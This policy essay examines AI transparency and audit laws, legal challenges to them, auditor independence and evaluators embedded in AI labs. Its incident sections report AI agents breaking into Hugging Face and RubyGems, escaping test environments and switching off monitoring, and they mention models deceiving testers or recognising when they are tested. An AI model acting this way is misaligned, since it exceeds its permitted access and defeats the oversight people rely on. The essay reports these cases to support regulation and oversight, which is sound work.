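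A few weeks earlier, in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit had blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. The state pointed out that only officials would read the assessments, but the court replied that the First Amendment can apply even when a company speaks only to the government. The Supreme Court had held the same in 2021, when it struck down California's requirement that charities give the attorney general the names of their major donors.

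The judges in the *NetChoice* case also contrasted the assessments with a rule that makes companies count the privacy requests they receive, and wrote that a duty to measure and disclose certain types of risk to the government "might not create a problem". This is encouraging for AI laws, but it was a passing remark about a duty the court was not ruling on.

In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate laws. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies with more than $1 billion in revenue must still report the greenhouse gases from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The court found that requiring companies to report the indirect emissions of others, such as suppliers and customers, probably violates the First Amendment, as does requiring them to publish a report every two years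 on the financial risks they face from climate change. At the January hearing, according to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit’s SB 261 Oral Argument* (2026), the judges had explored the distinction between standardised data and narrative that depends on judgement.

What happened to the climate-risk report should worry the drafters of AI laws, because a frontier AI framework is also a company's account, in its own words, of an uncertain danger. Experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. California can argue that the framework covers harm the company's own product might do to other people, while the climate report covered harm the climate might do to the company. That makes the framework more like a product warning, though the glyphosate case shows that product warnings can fail too.

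### xAI and the training-data law

The first big legal test for AI companies is a lawsuit over California's AB 2013. Since January 2026, the law has required developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data used to train their models. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the data's sources, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech, takes the company's trade secrets without compensation and is too vague.

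In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Extracts from his ruling in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that he considered the summaries commercial speech because they help customers choose between models. He was tempted to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test but used intermediate scrutiny, since the Supreme Court has rarely applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. xAI had to show that it was likely to win, and he found only a "distinct possibility" that it would. Its vagueness claim failed at this stage largely because the statute lists the topics the summaries must cover. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that Bernal also faulted xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals".

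According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled by 28 November. The law remains in force while the appeal is pending. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, a fair question because the statute's list of topics is open-ended.

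The decision could affect much more than training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that lawyers fear a broad ruling for xAI would endanger SB 53 and the New York and Illinois acts. Even the intermediate test would give companies firmer grounds to sue. Opponents of the suit quoted in the article think xAI will probably lose. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief from a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports California and argues for relaxed review of laws that give people accurate facts about commercial products.

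AB 2013 is producing little information. OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad sources, such as public material and data from partners, and gives the start of collection as around 2018. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that if the attorney general accepts summaries this broad, xAI will find it much harder to argue that the law takes its trade secrets. SB 53 protects trade secrets differently, by letting companies redact them and still comply.

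### Asking for facts

The safest duty under these rulings is to disclose facts about the company's own product. For example, a company can be required to state how many of the 40 tasks its model completed, which an auditor can check. Requiring it to explain whether the model endangers the public would compel an opinion on a subject that experts dispute. Factual questions also leave the least room for boilerplate.

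The exception is the open question about the three risks that most worry the testers, because it plainly asks for opinions. A drafter who wants to keep it should send the answers to the regulator, put the question in its own section, and add a severability clause, an instruction to courts to keep the rest of the law if they strike down one part. The children's online safety law in the *NetChoice* case had no such clause, and several neighbouring provisions fell along with the assessment requirement because they referred to it.

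Confidential filing may help a law in court, depending on the law's purpose. The *NetChoice* judges accepted that confidentiality might show some effort to limit the burden on speech, but said it could also defeat the aim of informing the public. A legislature can defend a confidential report more easily if its stated aim is for officials to prevent disasters than if it is to inform consumers.

Courts have not yet decided how this applies to a frontier safety law. The *X Corp.* ruling left open whether California could require platforms to describe how they enforce their rules in general, without mentioning hate speech or the other categories. That is the part of the law most similar to a duty to describe safety procedures.

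The definition of commercial speech is also unsettled. Bernal treated the training-data summaries as commercial because they inform buyers, but frontier AI laws mainly protect people who will never buy the model. The state's interest in preventing mass deaths is far stronger than its interest in helping shoppers, yet a report written to prevent mass deaths may look less commercial and so face the harder test. A drafter can reduce this risk by stating in the statute that the report also serves businesses that build products on the model and need to know how it fails. A court could then treat the report as information about something those businesses are buying.

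## Checking what is disclosed

Companies can answer factual questions falsely, so even a well-worded question tends to produce boilerplate eventually if nobody can test the answers. Suppose developers A and B both run the 40 network-intrusion tasks, and A's model completes 11 while B's completes 25. If no outsider can check, B can report 11 too, and readers who realise this will have little reason to trust A's honest figure. Being precise still puts A at a disadvantage, because its rivals learn something and a lawyer can quote the figure if it turns out to be wrong. A's easiest course is to write that it tests its models rigorously, and B will readily write the same.

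### What an agency needs

Disclosure laws appeal to legislatures partly because they are easy for an agency to start. In their late 2023 essay *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues point out that officials can demand all "relevant" or "material" information without knowing how a language model works. But officials need that knowledge to tell whether the answers are true. The researchers draw on work in other fields suggesting that disclosure works best when readers can understand it, act on it and verify it. To find false statements and omissions, an agency needs audit staff or informants inside the company.

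American food labels show why disclosures need to be checked. The labels use a standard form with numbers and serving sizes, so they avoid most of the faults of a risk-factor section. But the Food and Drug Administration cut back its random sampling, and the Government Accountability Office concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry.

The federal government has also struggled to get accurate information from its own agencies. A 2020 executive order required agencies to publish lists of the ways they use AI. At most half of the agencies known to use AI did so, and Customs and Border Protection refused to count its face-scanning system as AI. Outsiders had compiled an earlier list, which took about 30 Stanford students more than a year.

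A frontier AI regulator would have few filings to read but would lack people who can tell whether a test result is plausible, since fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into public service in 2022. The essay's co-authors included Rishi Bommasani and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who later helped lead the California report. SB 53 followed that report but set up no routine for testing what companies file.

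A small agency can still check a lot by sampling, as European chemicals officials do with registration dossiers. The developer of the hypothetical Model K reported 11 successes in 40 tasks and had promised to delay release at 15. Suppose the true score was 15 and the developer recorded four successes as failures. If officials pick eight of the 40 tasks at random and repeat them, they have a 61% chance of picking at least one of the four. They would need several attempts at each task, because a model may succeed once and fail the next time. They would also need the same version of the model with its refusal training removed, which SB 53 doesn't require a developer to provide.

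### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Governments that lack staff often leave the checking to private auditors, whom the audited company usually chooses and pays. The Indian state of Gujarat has done this since 1996 for factories with a high potential for pollution. The rules were strict on paper. An audit firm could serve the same plant for only three years in a row, its teams had to be recertified every two years, and the regulator could strike it off for a false report. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type, would have cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the readings.

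Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe an experiment that they ran with the state's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put about half of the plants, chosen at random, under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
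- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks, to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees for each audit, and the rest got 40,000 or 35,000.

To test how accurate the old system was, the researchers also sent engineers to repeat readings at a sample of the other plants, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported about 85% of pollution readings as within the legal limit, but only 56% of the repeat readings were, so about 29% of the auditors' readings were false passes. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit. For airborne particles, 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'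 readings.

Under the new system, false passes fell by about 80%, to roughly 5 readings in 100. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at plants that hadn't chosen them. That rules out the explanation that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors.

Six months after the last audits, these plants polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants. Accurate audits would probably have changed much less if the regulator had never acted on them.

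Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, although evidence from the second year suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another, and an invented example shows why. Suppose an auditor makes $1 million a year from a client and expects to keep it for ten years, but will lose it by reporting a violation. Honesty costs the auditor $10 million. If officials recheck one audit in five, and a false report costs the auditor a licence worth $30 million, lying costs $6 million on average, so the auditor lies. If auditors are assigned at random, an honest report costs them nothing, and the same rechecks are enough to deter lying unless the client offers a bribe of more than $6 million.

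About 30% of plants submitted no audit under either the existing system or the reformed one, though some may have been exempt. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not carry over to other industries or countries. An engineer can measure particles in a chimney with a standard instrument and compare them with a legal limit, but AI has no such limit for catastrophic risk. Still, the same conflict of interest arises when an AI company hires the auditor that will judge it.

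### Who picks the AI auditor

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and the developer will hire and pay the auditor, as in Gujarat's old arrangement. The act forbids the auditor to have a financial interest in the company, but the fee for next year's audit presumably doesn't count, since otherwise no auditor could take the job. Gujarat had similar safeguards, a three-year limit and the threat of decertification, and they didn't stop the false reports.

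California has begun trying to create a supply of competent checkers. According to a press release from the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Newsom has ordered state agencies to fast-track both laws.

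The registry would let California copy the Gujarat experiment. Developers could pay into a common fund, and officials could draw each year's auditor at random from the registry and have a second firm repeat some of the work. Developers would object that a randomly chosen auditor might work for a rival next year. Drafters could partly address this with a cooling-off period and a rule that auditors read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises. Random selection would also make little difference until the registry lists more than two or three firms that can do the job.

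On 18 November 2026 California published recommendations that go much further. Under them, the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. The legislature has not yet acted on these proposals. They would partly reverse Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* notes that the vetoed bill contained mandatory audits. The same analysis rates SB 53 "vague" on accountability and calls what the law produces "disclosure of intentions".

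In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, developers also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The companies will choose the auditors, and a company that picks a lenient one would not be breaking the law, because the accord is voluntary.

An auditor can already check whether a company ran the tests it described, on the version it released, and reported every run. This requires access to records more than an agreed theory of catastrophic risk. The usual objection to compulsory audits is that neither the auditors nor the standards are ready, which is partly true. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they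 should report. An auditor asked to certify that a model is safe would therefore have little to go on. But Gujarat had certified auditors and exact legal limits, and 29 readings in 100 were still false, so better standards alone won't make auditors honest.

Another weakness of auditing a company against its own promises, which better auditors can't fix, is that the promises can be vague. Illinois's auditors will judge developers largely against frameworks the developers wrote, and a developer that promises outside tests "where appropriate" will pass almost any audit. Someone drafting a rule can avoid this by having the auditor also verify answers to a few fixed questions, such as the number of tasks completed.

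### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor who visits once a year sees only what is left in the records. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model also comes too late. Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company uses a model internally before release, and many depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo gives the example of July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Apollo says the problem arose much earlier in development than the stage outsiders usually test.

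Developers have recently started to give outside evaluators internal access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to get access similar to an employee's. The older terms, which applied to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), let Anthropic veto METR's review or redact any part of it. Anthropic used neither power, but readers had to rely on METR's statement that this was so. Under the new terms, Anthropic can redact non-public information but can't block a report, and METR can tell readers about any redactions and whether the conclusions depended on what was removed.

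The first results under these terms appeared in November, and they show how much a redaction right can remove. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could speed up rival developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

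Access was still useful because METR could compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's public risk report for August said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly exceed two, though it considered the estimate more likely to be too high than too low. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but it sounded more certain than the private one, and no outsider could have noticed this from published documents alone. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but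 considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

Outside reviewers can also get a company to improve its case. METR judged that an Anthropic report from February 2026 did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In May, METR (2026) wrote that it expected Anthropic to change the public version after the review.

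OpenAI agreed terms with four groups in November. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models.

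Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can make the refusal public, much as a register of trials makes a missing result public.

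| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | What the checker may publish | What the company may remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | The developer | The company publishes a summary and the redacted report | Trade secrets, security details and similar material |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic, older terms | Anthropic | A review, unless Anthropic vetoes it | Anything |
| METR inside Anthropic, new terms | Anthropic | Its findings, and whether redactions affected them | Non-public information |
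| Apollo inside OpenAI | OpenAI | Two reports, and an account of their limits | Confidential information, and employees' statements that OpenAI won't confirm |

Critics say that OpenAI has delivered less than it promised. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December Apollo itself was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the work. Researchers from a group called Nightingale warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Mowshowitz also criticizes OpenAI for falling short of the pledge but is glad that it voluntarily let credible groups in. Even limited access can produce useful findings.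 In October 2026 METR reported that testing inside OpenAI had revealed unpublished gaps in how the company monitored its own AI agents.

Who should pay evaluators is less clear than what they may publish. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially, but it also says there is no settled system for funding them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture, another of its evaluators, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that make the models. Goodfire's position is also awkward, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and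 that Goodfire turned it down.

Bank supervision offers a stronger model. Supervisors station examiners inside large banks, and the examiners work for the government, which can require access. METR and Apollo have only the access that a company agrees to give, and they may want to be invited back. A statute could keep the same evaluators but change who appoints them, give them a fixed term that the company can't cut short, and limit redactions.

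### Employees who know better

Employees may be the only people who know that a company planned a test and then dropped it, or that a manager asked for a result to be suppressed. They are especially important under SB 53 because enforcement will depend heavily on tips. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed whom the law protects and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted.

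The whistleblower protections in SB 53's final text cover employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act, to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel. A software engineer on an unrelated team who sees a falsified test score is not covered. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for reporting a breach of the law to the government, but it helps less when a dangerous practice is legal, as many still are under SB 53.

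Whistleblowers also need filings specific enough to contradict. If a company reports that its model completed 11 tasks, an engineer who knows it completed 19 can prove the report false, but nobody can disprove a claim that the company "rigorously evaluated" its model. Stricter disclosure questions and better employee protections therefore make each other more useful.

The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI are not those companies' employees, so SB 53's protection probably doesn't cover them, nor does it cover contractors who run tests. For now they depend on the terms of their agreements for protection. A legislature could protect anyone whom a developer has given access to its models or test records, whatever their job title, and void any contract term that stops them from reporting safety concerns to the state.

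## What frontier developers have disclosed so far

California's SB 53 had been in force for eleven months by early December 2026, but much of what developers publish is older than the law. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so it is hard to credit the law with the existence of these documents. Their content is easier to judge, using the four tests of usable evidence: whether a statement is new, specific to the product, checkable by others and able to change a decision.

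### Passages that pass and passages that fail

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released on 3 September, describes Astra as "our first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability", the top level in OpenAI's framework. This was a strong disclosure because it gave new information about a named model that outsiders could check. The UK government's AI Security Institute later tested the model's cyber ability. The disclosure also accompanied a decision, announced before the launch in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, to give only a group of testers the model's most advanced cyber abilities at first.

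OpenAI then wrote that "we significantly strengthened our protections". Any developer could write that about any release, and someone who reads only the summary can't tell how strong the protections were before or are now. Summaries need a few sentences like this, and the full system card gives more detail.

Anthropic rates risk in words in its cards, including alignment risk, which is roughly the danger that a model itself acts against its developer's intentions. On 25 June Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its card for Claude Fable 5, which had described this risk as "low" while the body had "very low". A month later Anthropic relied on that rating in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, arguing that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed "no new concerning alignment properties". Anthropic later put the risk at "low rather than very low" in its card for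 Claude Fable 5.1, because recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

That last change is useful to disclose because it concerns a named model, gives a reason, and is something a company might prefer to leave out. But outsiders cannot check a risk level given only as an adjective. The phrase about Opus 5 is less informative, since it would fit almost any new model from any company. It also ties the rating of Opus 5 to the rating of Fable 5. If the doubts that raised the risk for Fable 5.1 also apply to the earlier models, the Opus 5 rating is out of date, and a reader has to compare three documents to notice.

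OpenAI's levels describe a model's capabilities, while Anthropic's wording describes how likely the company thinks a disaster is. The public cares more about the likelihood of disaster, but outsiders can check capabilities much more easily. A drafter should probably ask developers for both and have the auditor start with capabilities.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave results for an unreleased system called Model 2. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* reports that it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's own researchers. Two earlier models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, had scored 54.8% and 50.3%. A regulator could use these figures to ask what the company will do when the next model reaches 70%.

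Mowshowitz could only guess why Anthropic had not released Model 2. The model might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to sell, or likely to speed up rivals. These explanations would call for very different responses from a regulator. The report also covered events only up to 15 July, so its information was a month old when it appeared. Mowshowitz thinks a month's lag would have been fine a year earlier but now seems long.

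Both companies keep dated lists of the changes they make to a card after publishing it. These lists are close to the marked-up copy that would have helped investors read risk factors. On 22 September OpenAI (2026) noted in the GPT-6 Astra card that it had updated some of its alignment tests, and it added the model's results on the new versions in an appendix, so readers can tell a change in the model from a change in the test. Anthropic's June corrections fixed an error in its account of a benchmark that few people would have caught without the list. Anthropic had described a grading change that it had not yet made when it produced the published scores.

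*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, an outside review on the forum LessWrong, puts Anthropic's card for those models at over 200 pages and concentrates on what has changed since the previous cards. Many of these pages contain test results, unlike the risk factors in annual reports. But Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often recognise when they are being tested. A precise and honestly reported score can therefore still understate a model's risk.

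### What the Transparency Index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, is the best-known attempt to measure what developers disclose. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025), scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale for what they reveal about one flagship model each, on topics from training data to risk reduction and economic impact. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, and the companies were most secretive about training data and computing.

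That fall probably exaggerates the change. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, a summary by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), notes that this was the first edition to revise the original indicators. The researchers added harder questions about how companies acquire data and monitor use, and they scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The added companies can't explain why Meta's own score dropped from 60 to 31, but the harder questions may explain part of it. Rescoring the 2024 models on the 2025 questions would show how much.

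Differences between companies' scores are more reliable than the trend over time, because all the companies face the same questions in any one year. Stanford (2025) describes three clusters, around 75, 35 and 15 points. It concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it, and hardly at all on industry-wide incentives. This finding is the best argument in the index for a law, which would set the same minimum for every large developer.

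However, the index is a poor guide to catastrophic risk. IBM came top with Granite 3.3, a family of small models that few people would expect to help with a cyberattack, and a company with little to hide can easily answer the index's hundred questions. It also matters who supplies the answers. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six, including Anthropic's.

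The 2025 scores also cannot show whether SB 53 worked. They cover models such as OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Grok 3, all released before the law took effect. The next edition will be the first to cover models released under the law, and keeping the same questions would make it more useful to legislators.

### The Midas Project's complaint

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026 and rated it "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. The Midas Project argued that under OpenAI's framework, this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that the company seemed to have released the model without them.

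OpenAI denied any breach and called the framework's wording "ambiguous", according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI had explained this reading in the report it published with the model. It judged from indirect tests and its own experts' opinions that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

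The two sides disagree about what the framework means and what the model can do. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode found the documents unambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI system already had the world's top scores on autonomy benchmarks. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so even a court that accepted its reading of the framework would have trouble deciding whether the exception applied.

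The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, so outsiders can't tell whether the state accepted OpenAI's explanation, rejected it or never looked into it. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible breach embarrassing because the law requires so little of companies, which only have to choose their own plan, describe it honestly and follow it.

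The weakness is that OpenAI interpreted its own promise in the document that announced the product. SB 53 gives developers 30 days to publish a changed framework, and that deadline can fall after the model is already on sale. A better clause would treat any clarification that relaxes a safeguard as a change, and apply it only to models released after the clarification. OpenAI could still have fixed the wording, but only before it needed the exception.

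### Six facts and how they came out

System cards cover what a company chose to test. Several of the most important facts about AI risk in 2026 reached the public in other ways.

| What became public | When it happened | When the public learned | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | July | 16 July, without a culprit; 21 July, with OpenAI named | The victim, then a voluntary report |
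| An unreleased Anthropic model beat earlier ones at research work | By mid-July | August | Voluntary report |
| OpenAI agents apparently attacked RubyGems, a library of code for the Ruby programming language | May | September | Outside researchers |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in alignment tests | Before its planned October release | 28 September | Press report |
| OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times | Dates not public | 16 November | State investigation |
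| Two OpenAI models took over the hardest simulated network of the UK AI Security Institute | Models released in September and November | 1 December | Government institute |

The public learned none of these six facts from a report that SB 53 requires. This is limited evidence against the law, because companies send their incident reports to the state in confidence. But anyone who judged the danger only from what the law made public would have missed all six.

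### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. It did not then know which model had driven them, according to Scientific American. A timeline on software developer Simon Willison's blog shows that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day to ask whether OpenAI itself had been affected. OpenAI found signs of an attack on its own infrastructure on 19 July and announced on 21 July that its own agents were responsible.

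OpenAI's disclosure came five days after a victim's announcement. California alleges that by then OpenAI had ignored or missed signs over several weeks that agents were getting out of the test environment. If so, a law that only required OpenAI to report what it knew would have produced no disclosure before 16 July.

OpenAI's disclosures became more detailed after that. On 6 August, Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the agents had first broken into OpenAI's own systems and that the company was slowing its research to improve security. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. METR also investigated and counted about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack. Much of this is excellent evidence by the four tests, because it was new and detailed, Hugging Face could compare it with its own records, and several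 governments acted on it.

The most important gap was in OpenAI's report on the year's best-known AI accident. The report attributed much of the activity to "a highly capable, internal-only research model" but didn't say how much computing went into training it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, notes that public data can't confirm whether the model crossed the compute threshold above which SB 53 requires developers to report incidents.

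Even if it did, the incident may not have qualified, because most of SB 53's categories require death or injury. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, and nobody was reported hurt. California's Executive Order N-9-26 directs state officials to recommend a new definition that would cover events like this one.

Some of what officials knew in the first weeks came from the press. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), which a group of state attorneys general sent on 4 August, quoted news reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. The reports also cited four people familiar with OpenAI's practices, who said tests often ran so fast and produced so much data that employees struggled to keep up. The Iowa Attorney General, one of the group, complained that OpenAI had played down the breach and been vague in public.

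A state official had to quote a newspaper to the company under suspicion, evidently for lack of a better source. Two months later, OpenAI itself reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. It's unclear whether these were the same cases, but the leaks were at least roughly right.

### RubyGems and the European duty to report

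On 12 May the RubyGems security team announced that it was dealing with a major attack and had stopped new sign-ups. Nobody said who was behind it. Four months later three researchers, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx, published evidence that the attackers were probably OpenAI agents. Many of the uploads had "oai" in their names or author details, and the agents behaved much like others that OpenAI had already acknowledged as its own.

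Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*, reports that 2,000 packages were uploaded and that OpenAI said the agents' tasks were benign. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*, adds that the company was looking into the claims. Knowing that the tasks were benign doesn't help a regulator much, because a regulator needs to know what agents did, whatever they had been asked to do. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were only trying to do well on a test.

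The researchers said that OpenAI had not told RubyGems it was responsible. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, writes that either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own records after the Hugging Face incident, or it knew and kept quiet. He thinks both are bad, but they call for different remedies. Hiding an incident calls for a larger penalty, while a company that can't find its own incidents needs a duty to look for them. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that California require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

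OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the European Commission's AI Office. According to the institute, the company sent the office no such report about RubyGems and has been silent on whether it sent one about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. This fits a company that reports what has already become public, but the law was also unclear. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident was written before the drafters added rules for general-purpose models, and the harm to property it mentions seems to cover only physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice also count serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds a court.

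The Act also applies most clearly to models on the European market, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal one never meant for sale. The institute's argument for a duty to report rests largely on a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way. If the internal model had acted alone, the Commission might have had no clear right to be told about it.

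The European result also calls for caution because it tests a duty without penalties. The Commission could not fine anyone until 2 August 2026, after all three events. The institute suggests borrowing from aviation, where people who report mishaps get some protection from punishment. In a milder version, the AI Office would promise to treat companies that report everything as acting in good faith. The American amnesty for old chemical studies suggests that such a narrow promise could lead companies to disclose a lot of information.

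### A cancelled release and a government test

OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model had shown more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

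This looks like a framework working as intended, and OpenAI deserves credit for it. But SB 53 requires a transparency report only at release, so a firm that withdraws a product can keep the bad result to itself, as in the invented example of the $2 million test. A legislature could require developers to send the regulator a short notice whenever they cancel a release over safety. The notice should stay confidential, at least at first, so that developers aren't punished for canceling.

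On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models had compromised its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so. The institute disclosed that it had switched off the models' safeguards, that nobody was defending the network, and that a set-up mistake had given the models extra access at the start.

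That report has nearly all the information a good question should elicit, including a common scenario, a success rate, a cost and a comparison with an earlier model. The institute also concluded that the result supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating. Such agreement between a company's claim and an outsider's test is rare. But the test results came out almost three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, too late to help anybody decide whether it should go on sale.

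### California's suit against OpenAI

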